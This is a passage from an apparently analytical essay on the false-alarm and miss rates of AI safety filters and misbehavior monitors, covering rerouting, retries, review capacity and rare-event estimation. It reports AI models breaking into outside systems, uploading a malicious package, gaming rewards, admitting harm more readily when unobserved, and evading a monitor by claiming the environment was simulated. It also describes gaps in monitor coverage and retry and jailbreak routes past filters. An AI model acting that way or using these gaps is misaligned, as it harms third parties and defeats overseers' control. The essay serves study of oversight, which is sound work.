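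A false alarm annoys users less when the filter reroutes the request than when it refuses it, which justifies a lower threshold. Suppose that an answer from Opus is a tenth as annoying as no answer. In the bell-curve model, Landy's rule then lowers the best threshold by ln(10)/3, or about 0.77. A filter that started at *a* = 1% and *m* = 25% would move to *a* = 6% and *m* = 7.5%. This benefit depends on where people use the model, however. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the apps reroute automatically, but the standard programming interface blocks the request unless the developer has set up a fallback. Rerouting also prevents less harm than refusing, because a dangerous request still reaches a capable model, whose own safeguards may fail to stop it.

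Fortune (2026) noted at the launch that users had complained before about Anthropic's filters blocking harmless requests, and Anthropic conceded that this would happen again at first. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request must look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier, and that the margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to the same post, Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity filter. The new classifier blocks that one technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags more harmless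 requests during routine coding and debugging, one of the most common uses of the model.

A classifier that reads only text cannot distinguish some harmful requests from legitimate ones. A security professional testing a client's network and a criminal attacking it may send identical requests, and the classifier must give both the same score. For such pairs the ROC curve is the diagonal, and moving the threshold only reduces one error rate by raising the other. In its July description of the filters, Anthropic says that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization. It blocks these high-risk requests for everyone on Fable 5 until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. Its trusted access programs supply evidence missing from the text by vetting organizations before lifting some filters for them.

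#### Hidden and visible filters

One filter initially made Fable 5 less effective at requests for work on developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After an outcry, the company apologized and switched to visible rerouting, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

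In the explanation quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. This argument has some force, because an attacker who sees a flag knows the attempt failed and can use that to find the edge of the filter, so the developer needs a wider margin around the harmful region. But a harmless user who gets a deliberately worse answer from an invisible safeguard doesn't know to complain, so the company loses its best source of reports about false positives, and outsiders can't check its claim that there are few.

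#### The August update and the November pause

On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology reroutes by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to exempt more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Most everyday health and educational questions now stay with Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

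Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate, which depends on how the false alarms were cut. Suppose the old filter flagged 99% of harmless biology requests and the new one flags 15%. In the bell-curve model with a separation of three, moving the threshold alone would raise the miss rate from practically zero to 2.5%. If retraining also increased the separation to four, the miss rate would be about 0.16%. Users would see the same 85% cut in false alarms in both cases.

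The August post describes the alternative to a very broad filter as holding the model back for weeks or months. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. When a filter can't stay within the limits on both false alarms and misses, delaying release avoids exceeding either limit, but every prospective user has to wait for the model.

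### People who try again

All the miss rates so far describe a single attempt. Someone who wants a harmful answer can send another request after a refusal, which amounts to resampling until accepted, with the user running the loop. If each attempt independently gets through with probability *m*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-m)^k$$

| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
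|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A filter that stops 99% of harmful requests sounds strong, but it delays a persistent person by about 100 attempts on average.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Repeating an identical request may bring the same verdict every time, so it can succeed less often than the table suggests. People who learn from each refusal can succeed much more often. For instance, contractors with software help kept getting past the story filter that Ziegler and colleagues built, although it missed almost nothing in ordinary text. Once someone publishes a technique that works, others may succeed on their first attempt.

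Many serious harms require answers to a series of questions, which helps the defender. If a filter misses 1% of harmful answers and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts at each of ten necessary questions, the chance of getting all ten answers is only about 1%. With 500 attempts at each, it rises to 94%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same method works on every question, so both versions of Constitutional Classifiers concentrate on universal jailbreaks rather than the occasional harmful answer.

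#### Evidence from the whole account

The usual reply is that retrying also gives the developer more evidence. At a miss rate of 1%, someone who needs 100 attempts sets off about 99 flags. If the developer suspends an account at its third flag, the chance of success from that account falls from 63% over 100 attempts to 3%.

Harmless users rarely collect three flags if false alarms occur at random. If a million users, ten of them attackers, send 100 requests each and the false alarm rate is 0.05%, about 20 harmless users would reach three flags. About a third of the suspended accounts would therefore belong to attackers. That might be acceptable for a decision that a person can review and reverse.

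But false alarms cluster just as misses do. The same average false-alarm rate of 0.05% could come entirely from 2,500 users, perhaps toxicologists and security testers, if 20% of their requests look suspicious. Nearly all of them would reach three flags, and only about 0.4% of suspended accounts would belong to attackers. Flag counts would then mostly reflect users' professions and add little evidence of intent. The developer would need other evidence, such as verified employment or a pattern of rewording the same refused request.

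Attackers can also open new accounts. With three attempts per account, 33 accounts restore the original 63%, so the rule's protection depends on how hard it is to get an account and how well the developer can link accounts held by the same attacker.

Anthropic's policies for Fable 5 rely partly on this kind of evidence. In its launch announcement, Anthropic concedes that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. It therefore keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some testers withheld their private prompts because of this policy.

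Anthropic also bills some requests that its filters stop before any output appears, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The charge applies to biology, copying the model and frontier model development, the categories where Anthropic's false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. It doesn't apply to cybersecurity, so neither an attacker nor a programmer with a harmless debugging request pays when that filter stops the request before the model responds.

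## Misbehavior monitors and the capacity to review flags

A filter has to run while the user waits, whereas a monitor can check a whole conversation, or several hours of an agent's actions, and send the result to someone else. The monitor's false alarms don't annoy users unless the company acts on them, but they take up reviewers' time.

The usual pipeline starts with a record of each session, including the commands an agent ran and often its written reasoning. A classifier or a language model gives each record a suspicion score. The highest-scoring records go to a stronger model, to human reviewers, or to both in turn. The number of records that reviewers can read limits how high the false alarm rate *a* can be, much as users' patience does for a filter.

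### Two hundred reviews for a million sessions

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a week, ten of which involve misbehavior. Its monitor uses the bell-curve score from the first section, with a separation of three standard deviations. At *a* = 1%, the monitor raises about 10,000 flags a week, of which seven or eight are true cases. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take more than 40 people working full time.

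If the reviewers can read only 200 flags and choose them at random, they will find a true case about once every seven weeks. If they instead read the 200 highest-scoring sessions, they will find about three a week. This is the same as tightening the threshold until *a* is 0.02%, where the monitor catches 29% of misbehavior.

| Sessions read per million | False alarm rate *a* | Misbehavior caught | Sessions read per case found |
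|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% | 19% | 27 |
| 200 | 0.02% | 29% | 68 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 46% | 215 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 75% | 1,300 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 96% | 10,400 |

Hiring more reviewers is an inefficient way to catch more cases. Going from 200 reviews to 10,000 takes fifty times the work and finds 2.5 times as many cases. If traffic grows to ten million sessions and the company still reads 200, *a* has to fall to 0.002% and the share of cases caught drops to 13%. Improving the score helps far more. With a separation of 4.2, the original 200 reviews would catch 75% of cases.

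### Detection at a fixed false alarm rate

The score in this example has an AUROC of 98%, yet seven of the ten cases go unread. The team reads only 200 sessions in a million, so it uses only the first 0.02% of the range of false alarm rates. If two monitors' ROC curves differ only in that first 0.02%, their AUROCs differ by at most 0.02 percentage points, even if one monitor catches nearly every case at those rates and the other catches almost none.

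A monitor with a much lower AUROC can be the better choice when few sessions can be reviewed. For example, a monitor might score 60% of misbehaving sessions above every harmless one, perhaps because the agent writes down what it is doing, and score the other 40% no better than chance. Its AUROC is only 80%, but with 200 reviews it finds six of the ten cases, twice as many as the monitor with an AUROC of 98%. If the flags go instead to a second model that can read a tenth of all sessions, the monitor with the higher AUROC is better, catching 96% of cases compared with 64%.

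A developer choosing a monitor needs to know what share of misbehavior it catches at a false alarm rate the next stage can handle. Evaluators can't know every reader's review capacity, but they can report the detection rate at false alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, and plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that the region with low false alarm rates is visible.

### Miss rates by type of misbehavior

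Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples. Half of the samples show misbehavior, and each of those has a harmless counterpart for the same task. The samples fall into three types:

- *Safety and permission violations* include harmful answers and insecure code.
- *Sycophancy and bias* covers cases where a model answers correctly on its own but switches to a wrong answer that the prompt suggests.
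- *Specification gaming* means exploiting a loophole in how someone will judge the task, for example by hard-coding the expected results.

Across the 22 monitors, miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Monitors with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The table gives the false accept rate *m*, then the false alarm rate *a*, for four monitors that answered only yes or no.

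| Type (*m* / *a*) | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 49% / 29% | 1% / 47% | 6% / 40% | 14% / 52% |
| Sycophancy and bias | 29% / 25% | 33% / 21% | 24% / 18% | 49% / 14% |
| Specification gaming | 18% / 50% | 10% / 65% | 21% / 55% | 38% / 47% |
| All samples | 36% / 32% | 17% / 41% | 15% / 36% | 30% / 39% |

Even at the lowest false alarm rate here, 14%, a monitor would flag 140,000 of a million harmless sessions. DeepSeek-V3 catches nearly every safety violation but also flags almost half of the harmless samples of that type.

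Yang and colleagues also asked the monitors to quote evidence for each accusation. Gemini's overall miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, while its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. In the bell-curve model, the separation went from 1.4 to 1.3, so the new prompt mostly moved the threshold. Yang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about prompting in general. Qwen3-14B is an exception. Asking for evidence lowered its miss rate from 30% to 20% and slightly lowered its false alarm rate.

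With a separation of 1.4, a team reading 200 of every million sessions would catch under 2% of misbehavior. This estimate is probably too low for real traffic, because the harmless samples are hard to tell apart from misbehavior. In the gaming category, they still include the text that encouraged cheating, such as a note explaining how to influence an automated reviewer. A monitor may flag a sample because of the note even when the model ignored it. The four monitors are also cheap models, much less capable than the best current ones.

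Training a monitor on known misbehavior didn't help it catch other kinds. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on safety violations in code. Its miss rate for such code fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. When trained on their full set of examples, it still missed 70% of gaming, compared with 49% before any training. A developer who tested the monitor only on the kind of misbehavior it was trained on would get a misleading value of *m*.

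### Runs that fail quietly

Some agent failures show almost no signs that a monitor could notice. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* studies customer service agents that stop before finishing a task, report no error and sign off politely. A language model judge with 24 billion parameters labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Ranking the runs by the judge's stated probability gave an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, while ranking them by number of steps gave 0.72.

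The best single signal came from the model's internal activations. The detector records them at each step of successful runs, then scores a new run by how far its most unusual step lies from their average. It needs no examples of failure and reached an AUROC of 0.79, but this dropped to 0.62 for failed runs in which no tool reported an error.

Reading the runs this detector flags turns up failures five or six times as often as reading runs at random, even though most of its flags are false. The flag precision given earlier was 25% when one run in twenty fails and 6% when one in a hundred does, while a reviewer picking at random would find a failure 5% or 1% of the time. The paper therefore recommends using the monitor to rank runs for review. It also warns that an operator could use the same scores to drop failing runs quietly, and recommends keeping the alerts in the audit trail.

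### A model that assesses its own conversations

Running a separate monitor on every conversation means paying for a second model to process all the text. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then outputs whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment adds only a few words of input and output.

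At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labeled high priority. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

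Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is potentially harmful and one in 100,000 is high priority. Among a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000 potentially harmful ones, including nine of the ten high-priority ones. It would also flag 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000, so precision would be 7%. A team that can read only 200 flagged conversations would need the priority score to rank those nine near the top. That depends on how often harmless conversations get high priority scores, which the 1% false positive rate doesn't measure.

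The method is meant to detect misuse by people, so the model has little obvious reason to hide anything. Asking a model about its own misbehavior is less reliable. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about an incident in which it had attacked real systems, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

### Scanning 481 million transcripts

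That incident was one of four in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In September 2026, Anthropic described a search of about 481 million transcripts for other such incidents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

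The four incidents comprised seven runs, so about one in 1.3 million of the first-stage flags led to a serious case. Reading all 9.2 million flags at five minutes each would have taken one person about 380 years of full-time work. At this scale the second stage has to be a model, and no person will read the serious cases it misses.

How many cases a search confirms also depends on which behavior the company counts as bad. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases that Anthropic considered significantly less severe, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a fee or access token to reach data. If these cases count as bad outputs, both *q* and the precision of the same flags are higher.

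#### Sessions that no monitor scores

A monitor can also miss misbehavior because it never receives the transcript. Anthropic's first search, in July, covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the company hadn't realized involved internet access. Tests of a monitor's miss rate count only sessions that the monitor scored, so they leave out such cases.

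A single setting can leave far more exchanges unmonitored. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Most of those people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them.

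Everyday monitoring has similar gaps, because reading everything costs too much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes several monitors for the company's internal use of its models. One covers every extended-thinking response from common agent software. Another, which also receives the prompts, covers 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A second stage removes false positives, and about 50 sessions a week go to researchers for manual review.

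If sampling is random, a flawless monitor that checks 25% of actions has a 25% chance of catching a single bad one. If the agent repeats the behavior ten times, the chance of catching it at least once rises to 94%. If the monitor checks only 0.2% of actions, ten repetitions give a 2% chance. Sampling can therefore reveal repeated misbehavior, but it offers little protection against a single disastrous act. Repetition helps only if the monitor can recognize the behavior.

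Anthropic tested this last point on three of the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviors, but Anthropic deployed them after the incidents, so this was an easier test than catching unfamiliar behavior. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the fact caught two incidents and missed the one that worried Anthropic most, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted that explanation. A monitor that saw only the actions might have done better because it would not have read the explanation, just as a test result can correct a reviewer who has read a persuasive account of a faulty patch.

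#### Reviewers' mistakes

People also make mistakes when they review flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that check training environments, the tasks a model practices on during reinforcement learning, for flaws. Some environments let the model earn a reward by cheating. By spring 2026 the company was building environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each flag. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

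Low precision makes it easy for reviewers to dismiss true flags. If three of 200 flags are true, a reviewer who dismisses them all is right 98.5% of the time. Suppose reviewers wrongly dismiss one true case in five and wrongly confirm one harmless session in a hundred. From those 200 flags, they would confirm about 2.4 true cases and 2 false ones, so nearly half of the confirmed cases would be mistakes.

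### What a false alarm costs under each response

A developer can respond to a flag in several ways, and each makes a different false alarm rate tolerable.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Send the session to a second monitor | Some computation | Nothing directly, but it shortens the queue |
| Have a person review it later | A few minutes of the reviewer's time | Repetition |
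| Block one action | A detour, or a failed task | That action |
| Pause until a person decides | Idle time as well as the review | That action and later ones |
| End or restart the run | All the work so far | That action and later ones |
| Roll back training | Days of computation | A lasting change in the model |

The cheapest response is to add a second monitor that checks the first one's flags, so the first can flag more sessions. Anthropic compares this step in its chat filters to escalating a request to a manager. In the example of a million sessions, the first monitor could pass on 10,000, including 7.5 of the ten true cases. If the second kept 95% of the true cases and 2% of the harmless ones, people would read about 207 sessions and find seven cases, more than twice as many as they would find with the first monitor alone and a similar amount of reading. But the second monitor has to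 achieve those rates on sessions that already looked suspicious, which is harder than on ordinary traffic.

Reviewing a session afterward can't undo damage. Fifteen systems installed the package that Mythos 5 uploaded. In August, Anthropic added a classifier to its evaluations. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier immediately blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

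Ending a task because of a false alarm can waste many hours of work, since the runs in the four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. False alarms are also more likely in long runs because the monitor checks every action. With a false alarm rate of 0.01% per action and independent errors, a harmless run of 1,000 actions has a 9.5% chance of ending early. If the monitor only blocks the action it flags, the same run loses an average of 0.1 actions. A much higher false alarm rate is therefore acceptable when the monitor only blocks actions, although an agent that continues can look for another way to do what was blocked.

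Whether a developer should end flagged sessions automatically depends on how likely a flag is to be right. At the threshold that produces 200 flags, there are about 67 harmless sessions for each true case, so ending every flagged session is worthwhile if misbehavior does more than 67 times the damage of an interruption. At the threshold that produces 10,000 flags, misbehavior has to do about 1,300 times the damage of an interruption. A developer can use both thresholds, sending sessions above the lower threshold to a second monitor and stopping only those above the higher one.

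Restarting a flagged run until one raises no flag is a form of resampling, so it has the same weakness on tasks that often lead to bad outputs. In a simulated exercise modeled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Suppose a live monitor misses a quarter of such runs and raises no false alarms. Harm then gets through 20% of the time if the agent is stopped for good at the first flag, and 50% of the time if it is restarted until a run passes. For the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which took such actions about 30% of the time, the figures are 7.5% and 10%. Restarting is especially risky on an impossible task, because there is no legitimate solution to find. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise is solvable before they run it.

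Discarding training is the response to a flag that loses the most work. In February, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. For example, it wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. A rollback over a false alarm would have lost the same three days, so a developer needs much stronger evidence for this step than for opening a transcript. The developer could instead continue training and penalize whatever the monitor flags, but researchers have found that using a monitor as a training signal can teach a model to hide misbehavior instead of giving it up.

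## Measuring error rates when bad outputs are rare

The calculations so far assume that *m* and *a* are known, but a developer has to measure both. *a* is easier to measure because harmless outputs are plentiful. Measuring *m* requires bad outputs, and the rarer they are, the more a safety claim depends on a few examples or on substitutes for them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs a check on *n* independent bad outputs and it catches every one. That doesn't show that *m* is zero, because a check with a false accept rate of *m* catches all *n* with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. The largest *m* that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

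$$(1-m)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a tester sees no misses in *n* bad examples, they can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate *m* is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that *m* is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 bad examples without a miss. One miss raises the requirement to about 47,000, and two raise it to 63,000. If 1 output in 10,000 is bad, finding 30,000 real bad outputs requires labeling about 300 million outputs.

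Ziegler and colleagues' story filter missed 2 of 2,447 injurious snippets. By the same reasoning, the upper limit on its *m* is 0.26%, so the estimated 900-fold reduction in injuries could be as small as about 290-fold.

The examples also have to be independent. A tester could reach 30,000 by rewording 300 attacks a hundred times each. If the check treats all versions of an attack alike, the test counts as only 300 examples and shows only that *m* is below 1%. Even if verdicts on versions of the same attack have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for correlated judges gives an effective sample of about 2,750, which raises the upper limit on *m* to 0.11%. A developer who retrains the check on every miss and then reruns the same test will eventually find no misses, but that result doesn't put an upper limit on *m*.

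### Stand-ins for real bad outputs

Few developers have 30,000 real examples, so most write or generate some. The *m* they measure is an average over the kinds of bad output in the test set, weighted by how common each kind is there. Suppose a check misses 0.1% of blatant bad outputs and 20% of subtle ones. If a tenth of the bad outputs in real traffic are subtle, the true *m* is 2.1%. A synthetic set in which only 1% are subtle would give an estimate of 0.3%, and a red-team set in which half are subtle would give 10%. Adding more examples in the same proportions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

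In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before with a random sample of ordinary conversations, using each to predict how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave. Estimating how often a check misses misbehavior involves the same sampling problem. For types of forbidden content whose frequency had changed at least 1.5-fold between releases, the previously troublesome prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as chance, while the random sample predicted it in 12 of 13.

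Artificial examples are more useful for training a check than for testing it. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, from the research organization FAR.AI, trained probes on a model's internal activations to detect spam and dishonesty with only 1 to 10 positive examples. Adding many negative examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of positives and negatives. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse.

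None of this helps with testing. If a developer has ten real cases and saves them all for the test, a perfect score shows only that *m* is below 26%. Each case used for training instead raises that limit.

### Estimating the base rate from flags

A developer who knows both error rates can work out the base rate from the share of outputs that the check flags. Call that share *f*. Solving the earlier formula for a filter's refusal rate, *f* = *q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*a*, for *q* gives

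$$q=\frac{f-a}{1-m-a}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language model judges. It works well when bad outputs are common, but when they are rare, *f* and *a* are nearly equal, and a small error in *a* is large compared with the difference between them.

If the true base rate is 1 in 10,000, the filter with *m* = 10% and *a* = 1% flags 1.0089% of outputs. A developer who believes that *a* is 0.9% would estimate a base rate of 0.12%, twelve times the true one, and a developer who believes that *a* is 1.1% would get a negative estimate. An error in *a* changes the estimate of *q* by that error divided by 1 − *m* − *a*. In this example, an error of 0.1 percentage points in *a* changes the estimate by about 0.11 percentage points, which is eleven times the true rate. To estimate *q* to within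 half its value, the developer would have to measure *a* on about 19 million outputs known to be harmless.

Published calibration sets are far smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and people labeled 164 pairs to check its judgments. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, so *a* could be from about 0.7% to 9%. The study includes this uncertainty in its final intervals, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. A calibration set of that size can correct an estimate of 30%, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges, because 1 − *m* − *a* is close to zero.

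Reading a random sample of the flags works much better. The flag rate times the flag precision equals *q*(1 − *m*), the rate of caught bad outputs, which does not depend on *a*. In the example, 1,000 flags would contain about nine true cases, enough to estimate this rate to within about a third.

The value of *m* matters little if it is between 5% and 20%, but a great deal if it might be 80%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model judge that checked agents handling customers' transactions and recognized only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If a judge that weak reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be 29% to 56%, a range the paper offers only as a rough illustration. In part of the paper's data the judge reported no defects, and no formula can derive a base rate from that zero.

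### Unchecked outputs and wrong labels

Reviewers usually read little beyond the outputs a check flags, so they rarely see the bad outputs it misses. In the example of a million outputs, reviewers who read only the flagged ones would find the 90 bad outputs that the filter caught and none of the 10 it missed, so the filter would seem to catch every bad output.

Suppose they also read 10,000 of the outputs that passed. They have a 90% chance of finding no misses. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the share of passed outputs that are bad, or 297 misses among 989,911 outputs. With 90 catches, *m* could then be as high as 77%. Reviewers can get a more precise estimate by reading more of the outputs that scored just below the threshold and giving each one less weight. This helps if most misses scored near the threshold, but it won't find bad outputs that look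 entirely innocent.

Developers often replace the human reviewer with a stronger classifier, as in the test of Claude's self-assessment. If the monitor and the classifier miss the same bad outputs, the test can't detect those misses. For example, if the classifier recognizes 80 of 100 bad outputs, and the monitor catches 76 of those 80 but none of the other 20, the measured miss rate is 5% when the true rate is 24%.

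Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 grade both their simulated conversations and the real ones that followed. If GPT-5 can't recognize some kind of misbehavior, that misbehavior would be missing from both the forecast and the measured outcome, and the forecast would still look accurate.

Wrong labels can also make a good check look bad. If a share *e* of the examples labeled bad are really good, the check passes most of them, as it should, and the tester counts them as misses:

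$$\text{measured } m=(1-e)\,m+e\,(1-a)$$

With *e* = 1%, even a check that never misses appears to have an *m* of about 1%. Showing an *m* of 1 in 10,000 requires labels that are wrong no more often than that, but the judges of mathematical proofs described earlier were each wrong about 5% of the time.

The problem is worst when the examples come from ordinary traffic. Suppose a labeler recognizes all 100 bad outputs in a million but also mislabels 0.1% of the good ones. The "bad" set then holds 1,100 outputs, of which 1,000 are good, and a filter that misses 10% of bad outputs appears to miss 91%. Rechecking every apparent miss by hand corrects this with little work, but it can't find bad outputs that the labeler called good, since they never enter the test.

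### Certified accuracy curves

For a verifier that selects among answers, a developer can skip *m* and measure best-of-*N* accuracy directly. Developers usually plot accuracy against *N* and pick the highest point. With 64 noisy points, the highest is partly due to luck, and a separate error bar on each point doesn't account for that.

In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) construct a band that has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy at every *N* up to a chosen limit simultaneously. The guarantee holds for any distribution of answers and scores, as long as the draws are independent. For 100 multiple-choice questions and *N* up to 64, they certified the accuracy curve to within 1/32, or about 3 percentage points. They used 79,133 generated answers and 6,160 correctness labels, whereas a standard design with a fixed sample size needs 192,000 answers.

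Most of the saving comes from treating the benchmark as a fixed list. At *N* = 64, about three quarters of the variation in results arises because a model nearly always gets some questions right and nearly always gets others wrong. Testing every question equally often removes this variation. To measure the remaining variation, the audit runs best-of-*N* twice on each question and counts how often one run is right and the other is wrong. If the selected answer is right with probability *p*, this happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single run.

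The audit needs few labels because it grades an answer only if that answer outscores all earlier ones. The *k*th answer does so with probability 1/*k*, so a run of 64 answers needs about 4.7 labels on average.

The audit still has to draw many answers. A kind of wrong answer that turns up about once in 700 draws and outscores everything else could change accuracy at *N* = 64 by more than six points. Ruling that out takes many draws, for the same reason that a clean test of a filter needs many examples. The band also stops at the largest *N* tested, so extrapolating from small *N* remains impossible.

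The guarantee covers only the questions on the list. With 100 questions, extending it to the population they came from would widen the band by about 20 points in each direction, according to Sarkar and Baichoo's formula. Keeping the extra width to 3 points would take about 4,000 questions, and even 3 points is far too coarse for rare harms. Sarkar and Baichoo's lower bound implies that any valid method would need at least 370,000 answers on average to certify the same 64 points to within 1 in 10,000.

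### Failures too rare to sample

If each draw fails with probability *p*, a tester needs about 1/*p* draws to see one failure, as *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) notes. Importance sampling reduces that number. The tester draws outputs from a modified model *h* that fails much more often than the original *g*₀, then corrects for the modification:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_i\text{ is a failure}]\;\frac{g_0(x_i)}{h(x_i)}$$

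Suppose the original model fails once in a million draws and the modified one fails 10% of the time, with every failure 100,000 times more likely than before. A thousand draws from the modified model give about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/100,000, so the estimate is about one in a million. The estimate will be too low if the modification doesn't make some kinds of failure more common. If half of the original model's failures are of those kinds, the thousand draws will almost certainly include none of them, and the estimate will be about half the true value without anything in the draws to show the error.

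Much of the recent work looks for better ways to reach the failures:

- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust the model's own weights to produce *h*. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, with independent estimates of the true probabilities.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model but repeatedly shift the sampling budget toward partial outputs whose internal activations suggest that a failure is coming.
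- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes related work that steers a model's activations toward unsafe answers to a single fixed question. It also cites Jones and colleagues (2025), who forecast rare behaviors instead of estimating their probability directly. A forecast of that sort depends on a trend continuing beyond the range that anyone has tested.

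The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophic output without producing one. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. One version of the proposal approximates the activations in each layer of the network with a multidimensional bell curve and calculates how each layer transforms it, which gives an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

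The multiplication assumes that the features are independent. If one unusual input activates all 20 together, the true probability could be far higher than the estimate. The same error occurs when several checks share a blind spot. The center's methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in its experiments.

All of these methods need a detector to recognize failures, so they estimate how often the detector fires rather than how often failures occur. If failures occur once in a million outputs and the detector has a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, even a perfect estimate of the detector's firing rate is about a hundred times the true failure rate. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it doesn't know how to build the catastrophe detector that its proposal assumes.

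### Unfamiliar misbehavior

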